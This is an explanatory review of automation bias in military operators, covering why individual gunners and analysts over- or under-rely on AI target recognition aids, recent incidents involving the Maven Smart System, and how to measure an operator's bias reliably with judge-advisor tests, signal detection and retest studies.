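# Individual differences in automation bias among military operators

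## What automation bias is and why operators may differ in it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid more than its accuracy and the other available evidence warrant. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, mostly with aircraft cockpits in mind. It is now also a common concern in medicine and in military work, where soldiers and intelligence analysts use software that detects and labels possible targets. Operators differ in how prone they are to it. Some accept wrong labels that a second look would have corrected, while others reject correct ones. People who select or train operators, or who evaluate how well others do so, need to know whether these differences last and what, if anything, predicts them.

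### The errors of one gunner

For example, a gunner in an armored vehicle might search a thermal image for enemy vehicles. A target recognition aid (US Army papers call it aided target recognition, or AiTR) processes the same image, draws a box around whatever it classifies as a hostile vehicle, and sounds a tone. The gunner can still look at the outline inside the box, compare it with a map of friendly positions, or ask the vehicle commander.

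Suppose a detection aid puts a box around a friendly truck, and the gunner fires even though the sight plainly shows a truck. This is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from an aid. Later, an enemy vehicle shows half its hull from behind a wall. The aid gives no alert, and the gunner, who has stopped searching unaided, does nothing. This is an omission error, which means failing to act because the aid gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, links automation bias to cognitive offloading. A person leaves the checking as well as the detecting to the system, and watches both the system and the task less closely than the system's accuracy or the task's importance would justify.

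An operator shows automation bias when they had evidence against the aid, or could have got it in time, and gave it too little weight. A wrong outcome alone does not show bias. If the aid is right 95 times in 100 and dust hides everything except the aid's labelled box, a gunner who accepts the label will be wrong one time in twenty but will still have made the best identification anyone could. The stakes also matter, because a shot calls for more checking than a log entry.

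Dependence on an aid has two parts, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the aid gives an alert, as when the gunner swings the turret toward a new box. Reliance, in the narrow sense, means taking no precaution while the aid gives no alert, as when the gunner turns to the radio and lets the software search. Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors, and a gunner may have one habit without the other.

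Aids also make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A false-alarm-prone aid errs mostly by giving alerts when there is no target, so a sensible gunner double-checks its alerts but can relax somewhat when there are none. A miss-prone aid errs mostly by leaving real targets unmarked, so the gunner should act quickly on its alerts but treat their absence as only weak evidence that no target is present.

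Operators can also rely on an aid too little, which is called under-reliance. Algorithm aversion is a narrower term for rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is at least as good as one's own judgment. For example, a gunner might ignore every box after one embarrassing false alarm, even though the aid still finds more vehicles than the gunner does. Under-reliance can do as much harm as automation bias. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgment instead. Sometimes humans should barely intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs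 to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are not quite opposite ends of one scale. As Kahn and colleagues point out, a person who strongly over-trusts an aid cannot also be averse to it, but a person free of automation bias need not be averse. That person may be well calibrated, meaning that how far they depend on the aid matches how accurate it is. A test that counts only how often people follow wrong advice can mistake aversion for good calibration, because a gunner who switches the aid off gets a perfect score.

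### Four kinds of difference between people

Suppose two gunners use the same aid on the same images and one makes twice as many commission errors. The difference could come from their stable abilities, their attitudes, what they have learned, or their state that day. A personnel officer can address each of these causes in a different way.

Some abilities change little over years of adult life, and timed tests can measure them. Two of these come up repeatedly in research on target recognition aids. Attentional control is the ability to hold attention on one thing, resist distraction and switch between tasks. Spatial ability is skill at picturing, rotating and orienting objects and scenes. A gunner who loses track of the image whenever the radio crackles has less attention left for checking the boxes the aid draws. Stable abilities are well suited to selection because a score taken at recruitment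 should still describe the person two years later. Training is less useful because practice tends to raise scores on the practiced test far more than it changes performance on other tasks.

Attitudes are easier to measure, and the most important one here is trust propensity, a person's general readiness to trust machines before any experience with a particular one. A short questionnaire can measure it, so it can be used in selection, although an applicant may guess which answers the service wants. Attitudes also change with experience. A week with an aid that keeps mistaking rocks for targets will lower most people's trust in that aid, whatever their questionnaire score. Trainers can use this effect by showing operators the aid's failures along with its successes.

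Operators also differ in knowledge and experience, such as their familiarity with AI, years of service and hours spent playing video games. A service can select people who already know how image-recognition software goes wrong, or it can train the people it has. If the training is quick, it makes little sense to reject good candidates who lack that knowledge. The effects of experience are hard to study, however. People who play a lot of video games chose to play them, and they may have had quicker visual perception or better spatial ability to begin with. A correlation between gaming and good use of an aid therefore does not show that gaming would help anyone else.

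Fatigue, fear and overload are temporary states. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists stress, uncertainty and organizational pressure among the factors that complicate decisions made with AI, especially when time is short. An entrance test cannot identify who will be exhausted on a given night. Training under strain may help somewhat, but duty rosters, crew size and rest are more direct remedies. Temporary states also distort measurements of other differences between operators. A gunner tested after a night on guard, for example, may appear to have poor attentional control. If some people consistently cope with lack of sleep better than others, that resilience should be classed as a stable ability.

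### Why the question is practical now

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, puts many thousands of people in something like the gunner's position. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. The data company Palantir replaced Google on the project after employee protests led Google to leave in 2018. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user reviews the label, compares the available strike aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers about 80,000 by 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

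Maven's largest test so far was the war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan cites reported figures of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, with Maven at the center of the work. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal program with stable funding, by the end of September. It is less clear how far Maven had spread by then. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was still evaluating its options, and that people close to the work saw little public evidence of progress beyond fragmented deployments. A month later, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six,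 eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Pentagon figures from 2024, which Air Force Times repeats, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and at under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the system's performance since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, so operators need to adjust their trust as the software changes. An analyst who accepted every identification in poor visibility in 2024 relied on Maven far too much, while one who still distrusts the much better current model as much as the 2024 version relies on it too little.

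On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, and cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead blames people and old data, saying that reviewers had little reason to doubt they were looking at a military site unless they compared current satellite images with earlier ones. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary military assessment that fits parts of both accounts: intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, had long been a school, and it went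 onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

The details that would show whether Minab was a case of automation bias remain secret. It was one if somebody disregarded a warning because the target had come through Maven. If the reviewers saw nothing that contradicted the target and had no time to ask for more, the fault lay in the data and the schedule, and a better-calibrated reviewer would probably have approved the same strike.

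Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a second incident, from the spring of 2026. An analyst used AI to produce an intelligence report that falsely placed components of a nuclear weapons program aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and military planes were already in the air before anyone found the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has said publicly how the analyst used the AI or what contrary evidence was available, so we can't be sure in this case either.

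Governments had taken up the problem before either incident. The non-binding 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* had nearly 60 endorsing states by October 2024. Under one provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train personnel to understand what military AI systems can and cannot do, so that they judge each use in its context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias." The provision covers those who use AI and those who approve its use, including both the analyst who builds a target list and the commander who signs it. It does not specify how much training is enough or address how to select personnel. A provisional May 2025 text from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons is less specific about methods and calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible.

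### Three answers in dispute

One answer is to select operators who are less prone to automation bias. Armed forces already test recruits and keep some of them out of demanding jobs, so adding one more score would cost little, and the selection would happen before operators started work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, offered some support for this approach when she told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Schneider meant people who never ask where their data came from. But selection works only if the test is valid, meaning that its scores correlate with the later behavior they are supposed to predict, and only if there are enough candidates to turn some away. It can also backfire by selecting people who distrust every machine.

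The Political Declaration gives the second answer, which is to train people better. Kahn and colleagues agree, calling automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue." Their West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, though selection as well as training may explain the difference. Brennan likewise wants analysts who know when to question a machine's recommendation. Training is also practical, because a unit can give it to the crew it already has. But it may be less effective under fatigue and time pressure, and experiments on such training have given mixed results.

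The remaining answer is to change the aid and the working conditions, on the view that the person matters less than the other two answers assume. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. Critics at a Washington hearing in September made much the same complaint, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If the window is a few seconds, even an excellent reviewer can do little with it. Kahn and colleagues also concede that if, under standard procedures, personnel must trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors originate with senior commanders and not with a biased operator. The remedy after Minab was technical. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to re-review its underlying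 intelligence before it makes a recommendation.

Better software does not eliminate automation bias, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use an aid that is nearly always right get very little practice at noticing its errors. A platoon leader or the head of an analysis cell also cannot rewrite Maven, but can usually decide who uses it and what that person practices.

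The answers are not mutually exclusive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training, design and processes, after studying Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus cockpits, and Army and Navy air defense. Supporters of the different answers disagree largely on the factual question of how much of the variation in errors lies between people and how much between aids and situations. If the person matters most, the gunners who do worst with one aid should also do worst with a different aid a month later. If teaching matters most, gunners randomly assigned to a course should still outperform the rest long after it ends. If the aid and the conditions matter most, nearly everyone's errors should rise when a commander halves the review time, and the ranking of individuals should mean little. Testing any of these predictions requires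 a score for each operator that stays much the same when the operator is tested again.

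## How to measure one operator's automation bias

A gunner who identifies vehicles well and ignores the automated aid can get the same test score as one who identifies them badly and copies it. The two behave differently only when their own judgment conflicts with the aid's. To measure one operator's automation bias, a tester therefore has to create these conflicts deliberately, using images whose correct answers are known.

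### A test with two answers per image

Suppose a service tests a gunner on 200 thermal images, half of them showing hostile vehicles and half friendly ones. For each image, the tester should:

1. show the image without the aid and record the gunner's answer, along with how sure the gunner is;
2. show the aid's label, which is wrong on a share of the images that the tester chose beforehand;
3. let the gunner keep or change the answer while the image is still visible;
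4. compare the first answer, the label and the final answer with the truth.

Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, and Kahn and colleagues used a version of it with their West Point cadets. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI, and in 20 of them participants gave an answer before seeing the advice.

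Only images on which the gunner's first answer differs from the aid's label count toward the score. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the gunner relied on the aid or reached the same conclusion independently, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases. When there are only two possible answers, a disagreement means that either the gunner or the aid is right. The gunner can then keep the first answer or switch to the aid's, which gives four possible outcomes.

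| First answer | Aid's label | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Right advice followed |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Wrong advice followed (commission error) |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Wrong advice rejected |

Researchers have not settled on names for these outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, uses "detrimental adherence" for following wrong advice. It also counts every final answer that matches the AI's, including answers the person might have given anyway, so its figures cannot be compared with figures based on disagreements alone.

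The tester then calculates two rates:

- right advice followed ÷ (right advice followed + right advice rejected)
- wrong advice followed ÷ (wrong advice followed + wrong advice rejected)

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports the share of right advice followed, but for wrong advice it reports the share rejected, which is one minus the share followed. A tester needs both rates, because only a low score for right advice reveals a gunner who ignores the aid. One rate can also change without the other. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted more correct advice from the more reliable of two aids but rejected wrong advice about equally often with both.

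*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two rates into one number by dividing the right-advice rate by the wrong-advice rate. This ratio may work for a group but is risky for one person. Someone who follows 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice scores 1.7, and so does someone who follows 85% and 50%, although the second person makes far more commission errors. The ratio is also undefined for a gunner who never follows wrong advice.

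Signal detection theory does better, because it separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice-taking. Write H for the share of right advice followed and F for the share of wrong advice followed, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

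- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The value d′ shows how well the person tells right advice from wrong, with zero meaning not at all. The value c is positive for people who tend to reject advice of any quality and negative for people who tend to accept it. An operator with strong automation bias would have a c well below zero, further below than the aid's accuracy justifies. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z value, so analysts usually add half a case to each count.)

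Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when the advice was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, so on average people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, so they leaned toward rejecting both.

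The test is fairer if it accounts for people who change their minds on a second look whatever the aid does. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* compared how often people matched a teacher's choice when they could see it and when it was hidden, and used the hidden condition as a baseline. A gunnery test can do the same by offering a second look at some of the images without any label.

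The order of right and wrong labels matters too. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people supervised simulated search-and-rescue drones and received alternating batches of good and poor route advice. Those who saw poor routes first rejected more of the good ones for the rest of the mission. Experimenters usually vary the order between people, which is sensible for comparing conditions. A tester who wants to compare people should give everyone the same order, or some gunners will look averse to automation only because they saw wrong labels first.

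Finally, asking gunners for an answer before they see the label may protect them from the bias being tested. In a real vehicle, the label appears with the image, so the gunner has no earlier answer to defend. The test can reproduce this with a separate block of images that show the label from the start. If a gunner misidentifies 60% of wrongly labeled vehicles but 20% of equally difficult unlabeled ones, the wrong labels account for the 40-point difference.

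### A separate test for omission errors

A test that puts a label on every image can't detect omission errors. To measure those, the tester needs an aid that gives no alert for some targets and a second task that keeps the operator busy. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes a good model for such a test. Student pilots simulated flying by using a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, while a small display in the corner of the screen showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, 80 in each run of about 14 minutes. An alert warned of coming conflicts but was right 75% of the time. In the first experiment's basic version, it missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave false alerts for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. The pilots knew that it could make both kinds of mistake.

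A gunner's second job could be answering the radio while the aid searches the terrain and leaves some vehicles unmarked. The omission score is the percentage of unmarked vehicles the gunner misses with the aid on, minus the percentage of equally difficult vehicles the gunner misses with the aid off and the radio still going. The subtraction keeps misses caused by poor eyesight from being counted as over-reliance. A gunner who misses 50% with the aid and 20% without it scores 30 points.

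Every gunner should face the same mix of false alarms and misses, because scores from a false-alarm-prone aid and a miss-prone aid are not comparable. When Wickens and Colcombe made the alert more prone to false alarms, pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task. That version of the alert missed only 4 conflicts per run, far too few to say much about any one pilot. Eye tracking helps because it provides data even when the aid misses nothing. Wickens and Colcombe used it to record how much of the time pilots looked at the flying task instead of the traffic display.

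### Performance, trust and switching are poor substitutes

Overall accuracy depends on the operator's skill, the aid's quality and the operator's use of the aid, so it doesn't isolate automation bias. Evaluators are often tempted to use it because these tests take time and they already have the accuracy numbers. It is the most common such measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it.

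Two gunners can reach the same accuracy with an aid even if one makes more commission errors. Suppose each identifies 77% of vehicles correctly alone and uses an aid that is right 90% of the time. The first copies every label and ends up with 90%. The second, when the aid disagrees with him, follows 80% of its right advice and rejects 54% of its wrong advice. He also ends up with 90% if the aid's errors are unrelated to his own. The first gunner makes every possible commission error, and the second makes fewer than half of them.

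Self-reported trust is an attitude and is only loosely related to automation bias, which is a behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores for trust correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed an AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behavior. More trusting people also made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29), which looks more like a warning sign than following advice does. In Hartzler and colleagues' drone study, live trust ratings were modestly related to whether people accepted advice unread, checked it or dismissed it, but not to how well they did on the mission.

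*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), the most relevant military study, found no link between trust and use. In it, 17 active-duty aviators performed simulated flight tasks with optional automation. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system predicted how much they used it. However, with only 17 people, the study had a good chance of detecting only a correlation of about 0.6 or higher, so a moderate link remains possible.

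Even if trust did predict use, high trust might be deserved. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people with favorable views of a face-matching aid gained more from using it, although in the first experiment they reported those views only after the task. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests for competent AI use, argues more generally that a trust score can't establish good judgment. Good judgment requires adjusting trust to evidence about the system and acting in a way that fits the risk.

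The rate of switching to the aid's answer at least measures behavior. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this rate and a version for numerical answers, called the weight of advice. If a gunner estimates a range of 1,000 meters, sees the aid's estimate of 1,400 and settles on 1,100, the gunner has moved a quarter of the way to the aid's estimate, so the weight is 0.25. Neither measure depends on whether the aid was right.

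Suppose two gunners each disagree with the aid on 40 images, and the aid is right on 30 of them. Each gunner switches to the aid's label 30 times, a switch rate of 75%. One may have followed all 30 right labels and none of the wrong ones. The other, switching at random, will follow about 22 right labels and 8 wrong ones.

Simple agreement with the AI is even less informative. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined four medical studies with 330 clinicians and found that people and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but its index of how far the AI influenced decisions never rose above 0.27.

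### How much switching is justified

Whether an operator switches too often depends on how good the operator and the aid are. Let p be the probability that the operator's first answer is right and q the probability that the aid is right, and assume that their errors are independent. The operator is wrong and the aid right with probability q(1−p). The operator is right and the aid wrong with probability p(1−q). A disagreement over two choices can arise in no other way, so when the two disagree:

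**probability that the aid is right = q(1−p) / [q(1−p) + p(1−q)]**

If an aid is right 90% of the time and an operator is right 77% of the time, the probability that the aid is right when they disagree is 0.207 / (0.207 + 0.077), or about 0.73. For an operator who is right only 52% of the time, it is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.052), or about 0.89. The weaker operator may therefore be reasonable to switch more often, and a ranking based on raw switch rates would wrongly mark that operator as more biased.

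How often an operator should switch depends on how well they can tell when the aid is wrong, so 0.73 is not a target. An operator with no other information should side with the aid in every disagreement, because it is more likely to be right than wrong. One who could spot every bad label would switch in exactly 73% of disagreements. Most people are somewhere in between, since they are nearly certain about some images and guessing at others. If the stronger gunner is 95% sure of a particular answer, and that confidence is accurate, the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement drops to 0.32 and the gunner should keep the first answer. This is why confidence is recorded along with the first answer.

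In a standard signal detection model, even the best possible user of the 90% aid would often follow wrong advice. Assume that hostile and friendly vehicles are equally common, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that the strength of the gunner's evidence follows a normal curve. Assume also that the gunner is 77% accurate unaided and gets no new evidence on the second look. When the aid disagreed with the gunner's first judgment, a gunner who used it as well as possible would follow about 94% of right advice and about 70% of wrong advice. No other policy would produce fewer errors, so following seven wrong labels out of ten is not enough to show automation bias in this case. A test of bias should therefore include evidence that the gunner could use to catch a wrong label, such as a visible outline or a map of friendly positions. A gunner who has that evidence and still follows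 seven wrong labels out of ten is showing automation bias.

The benchmark also depends on how bad each error is. If shooting a friendly vehicle is nine times as bad as failing to shoot a hostile one, the gunner should fire only when the probability that the vehicle is hostile exceeds 0.9. Both 0.73 and 0.89 are below that threshold, so both gunners should look for more evidence instead of firing based on the aid alone.

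The independence assumption is also doubtful, because dust and distance make an image harder for both people and software. Berger and colleagues found signs of this overlap when they took cases where one person disagreed with the AI and checked the answer of a second person, who had worked without it. The second person's answer matched the AI's in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but differed from it in only 47% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A tester can avoid assuming independence by using the recorded first answers to calculate the share of disagreements in which the aid was right.

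Evidence is mixed on whether people adjust their switching to suit their own ability. Schultze et al. (2018) found some sign that they do across three studies with 793 participants, in which more self-assertive people took less advice but also made more accurate first estimates. Berger and colleagues found no such adjustment. Their weaker performers had more reason to take advice but did not differ systematically from the stronger ones in either d′ or c.

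Laboratory studies that compare people's use of an aid with ideal use mostly find that people rely too little on good aids. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people using a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how to combine two opinions. Their study is part of a line of work showing that operators fall short of the ideal. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people used a face-matching aid about as well as the least efficient models it tested. In *Leaving money on the table*, a study of 127 people, aided performance was furthest from optimal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

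This can be true even though Lyell and Coiera found that constantly accurate aids produce more automation bias errors. People may follow more of a good aid's wrong advice than of a bad aid's, and still follow less of the good aid's advice overall than they should.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits an operator's losses into those from following the aid too often or too rarely overall, and those from following it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two, the paper calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do if it had to switch to the aid's answer exactly as often as the operator does. The split can help someone running a crew choose a remedy. An operator who only misjudges the aid's accuracy may just need to see its test results, while one who switches on the wrong images may need more motivation to weigh each case,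 or a better display.

### How many wrong labels one person must see

One person's score depends on a small number of images. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each participant worked through 30 problems with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so a typical participant saw about 9 or 11 pieces of wrong advice. Some of that advice will have matched the participant's own wrong first answer, so it can't be used for scoring. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, wrong advice contradicted a person's first answer in 13% of cases, or about 4 in every 30.

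With so few trials, chance can easily hide a real difference between operators. Suppose one gunner truly follows 30% of wrong advice and another follows 50%. With five usable trials each, the better gunner will score no better than the other about 36% of the time. With 20 trials each, that falls to about 12%.

Psychologists express the same problem as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a single trial has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k similar trials:

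**reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]**

One yes-or-no response is a poor measure of a person, so this illustration assumes a low correlation between trials, r = 0.1. The score's reliability is then 0.36 with five trials, 0.69 with 20 and 0.90 with 80. A reliability of 0.69 is good enough for research on groups but a weak basis for rejecting a recruit.

A trial is usable only when wrong advice contradicts a right first answer. With a 90% aid and a gunner who is right 77% of the time, this happens on only 7.7% of images, so the test needs about 260 images to get 20 usable trials. A gunner who is right 52% of the time needs about 385, so a test of fixed length is least reliable for the weakest operators. A tester can save time by putting the wrong labels on images that most people identify correctly unaided. Making the aid wrong more often would also help, but people would soon notice, and the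 test would then measure how they treat a bad aid.

Low reliability also hides the causes of bias. A correlation between a trait, such as attentional control, and a bias score shrinks according to the reliability of both measures:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait test × reliability of bias score)**

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and automation bias is 0.40, and the trait test has a reliability of 0.80. The expected correlation is about 0.30 with 20 usable trials per person and about 0.21 with five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 90 operators in the first case and about 170 in the second. A study with 30 operators and a handful of wrong labels each could easily miss a trait that matters. It could also find a large correlation by chance, in which case a later study would probably find a smaller one.

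### Whether the score lasts

More trials reduce chance errors within a session, but they can't show whether a gunner will behave the same way next month. The best direct evidence on that question comes from research on human advice. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 healthy adults on the same task twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants bet on one of two colors after seeing the true odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading.

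Karvelis and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and near 0 if the first score does not predict the second. The correlation reached 0.61 for overall accuracy but stayed below 0.5, which they class as poor, for the tendency to follow advice. People also followed more advice the second time without becoming more accurate. Chance explained part of the instability, but for some measures most of it seemed to come from real changes in the person, perhaps in mood, motivation or energy, though they did not record those states.

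A stability of 0.5 would be a serious problem for selection. If a service removed the worst-scoring fifth of its gunners after one session, only about 43% of them would land in the worst fifth again on a retest, compared with 20% by chance. Stability could be higher for gunners, because 39 people is a small sample and an aid that labels vehicles may well produce steadier behavior than an adviser who might be lying. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that participants were unusually wary in their first session, and suggest comparing a second session with a third. A service could do this easily by treating the first session as practice.

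Whether bias carries over from one task or aid to another is even less certain. Ranes and colleagues' aviators handed over control more readily in tracking and resource management than in the other subtasks, and they followed more prompts to use the automation when their workload was higher. These are averages, so they don't show whether the same aviators used the automation most in every subtask. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track reliance over time and recommend checking whether the usual measures give similar results when similar people do different tasks. A service could run that check on its own gunners by retesting them with a different aid and different vehicles.

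## Attentional control and working memory

If an operator's automation bias carries over from one aid to the next, the operator's limited attention is a plausible cause, because checking any aid takes attention. Researchers in this area have studied two overlapping abilities, attentional control and working memory. Working memory is the capacity to hold a few pieces of information in mind while using them.

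### Why a busy operator might not check

A careful gunner who sees a new box on the thermal image breaks off from the radio, finds the spot, compares the outline with the aid's label, recalls where the friendly vehicles are and then picks up the conversation again. All of that takes attention from other work, so a check is worth making only if:

**chance the aid is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the attention used**

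Suppose an aid mislabels one vehicle in ten, and a gunner who acts on a wrong label loses 100 points. A gunner who would catch 80% of the wrong labels gains an average of 8 points per check. If each check also loses 4 points through missed radio messages, that gunner does better by checking. A gunner who loses track when switching between jobs might catch only 50% of the wrong labels, gaining 5 points per check but losing 7 on the radio, and would do better by accepting every label.

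The distractible gunner in this example would make every possible commission error, but a warning about over-trusting machines would help little. Fewer simultaneous tasks would help more, as would a display that makes the evidence quicker to compare.

If this account is right, differences between operators should widen as workload rises. They should also be larger with an aid that misses targets than with one that gives false alarms, because finding an unmarked vehicle means searching the whole scene, while dismissing a false alert takes one look. Two operators who trust an aid equally may still treat it differently, because checking it takes more effort for one than for the other.

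### The Army gunner experiment

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, ran the military experiment that bears most directly on this idea. Earlier studies by Wickens, Dixon and others had reached different conclusions about whether an aid's false alarms or its misses do more harm. Chen and Terrence suspected that the answer depended on the operator.

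The 24 participants were students, 20 men and 4 women. Each played the gunner of an armored vehicle on three simulated drives of about 15 minutes. Each route had ten hostile targets to shoot and ten civilians to report aloud. Meanwhile, the student searched for other targets with a ground robot and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds, for example about which radio call signs to listen for. On one drive the student only watched the robot's video, on another also examined still images while the robot drove itself, and on a third steered the robot with a joystick. Students rated the joystick drive the most demanding and the video-only drive the least.

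A target recognition aid showed the direction of hostile targets with a dot on a diagram of the vehicle and a vibration from one of eight small devices around the student's waist. It never marked civilians. Half the students had an aid prone to false alarms, and half had one prone to misses. Both aids were right 12 of 20 times (60%), but alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were much less likely to be correct.

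| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Target and alert (hit) | 10 | 2 |
| Alert but no target (false alarm) | 8 | 0 |
| Target but no alert (miss) | 0 | 8 |
| No target and no alert (correct rejection) | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of a target after an alert | 56% | 100% |
| Chance of a target without an alert | 0% | 44% |

A gunner could therefore skip any terrain that the false-alarm-prone aid left unmarked, but with the miss-prone aid could never stop searching.

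Chen and Terrence measured perceived attentional control with a 21-item questionnaire, which asks people to rate statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another." They compared the 12 lower scorers with the 12 higher scorers. The table shows the average share of hostile targets that each group found.

| Robot task | False-alarm-prone aid, low scorers | False-alarm-prone aid, high scorers | Miss-prone aid, low scorers | Miss-prone aid, high scorers |
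|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 82% | 74% | 60% | 62% |
| Examining still images as well | 66% | 47% | 49% | 60% |
| Steering by joystick | 72% | 59% | 40% | 64% |
| Average | 73% | 60% | 50% | 62% |

The effect of the type of aid differed between the two groups, and this interaction was statistically significant at the 5% level (F(1,16) = 7.358). If there were no real interaction, chance would produce an F value at least this large about 1.5% of the time.

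Chen and Terrence conclude that low scorers relied on whichever aid they had. This helped them with the false-alarm-prone aid, because following its alerts led to every target. They relied too much on the miss-prone aid, and made omission errors because they searched too little when it gave no alert. High scorers trusted their own search instead. With the false-alarm-prone aid, they missed four targets in ten, although it had alerted them to every one. In an earlier experiment, students with a perfectly reliable aid had found over 80% of targets.

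Neither group was better calibrated overall. A unit that picked gunners for high self-rated attentional control could expect fewer omission errors with a miss-prone aid, but more ignored alerts with a false-alarm-prone one.

The robot task showed the same interaction (F(1,16) = 4.801), and the spoken questions showed a similar trend that was not significant. Chen and Terrence also report a significant interaction for civilian detection, which they used to estimate how much attention students gave the gunnery screen. High scorers spotted more civilians with the miss-prone aid, as expected if they were watching the terrain more closely. But the published value, F(1,16) = 3.602, is below the 4.49 needed for significance, so either the figure is a misprint or the result was not significant.

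### How far to trust the result

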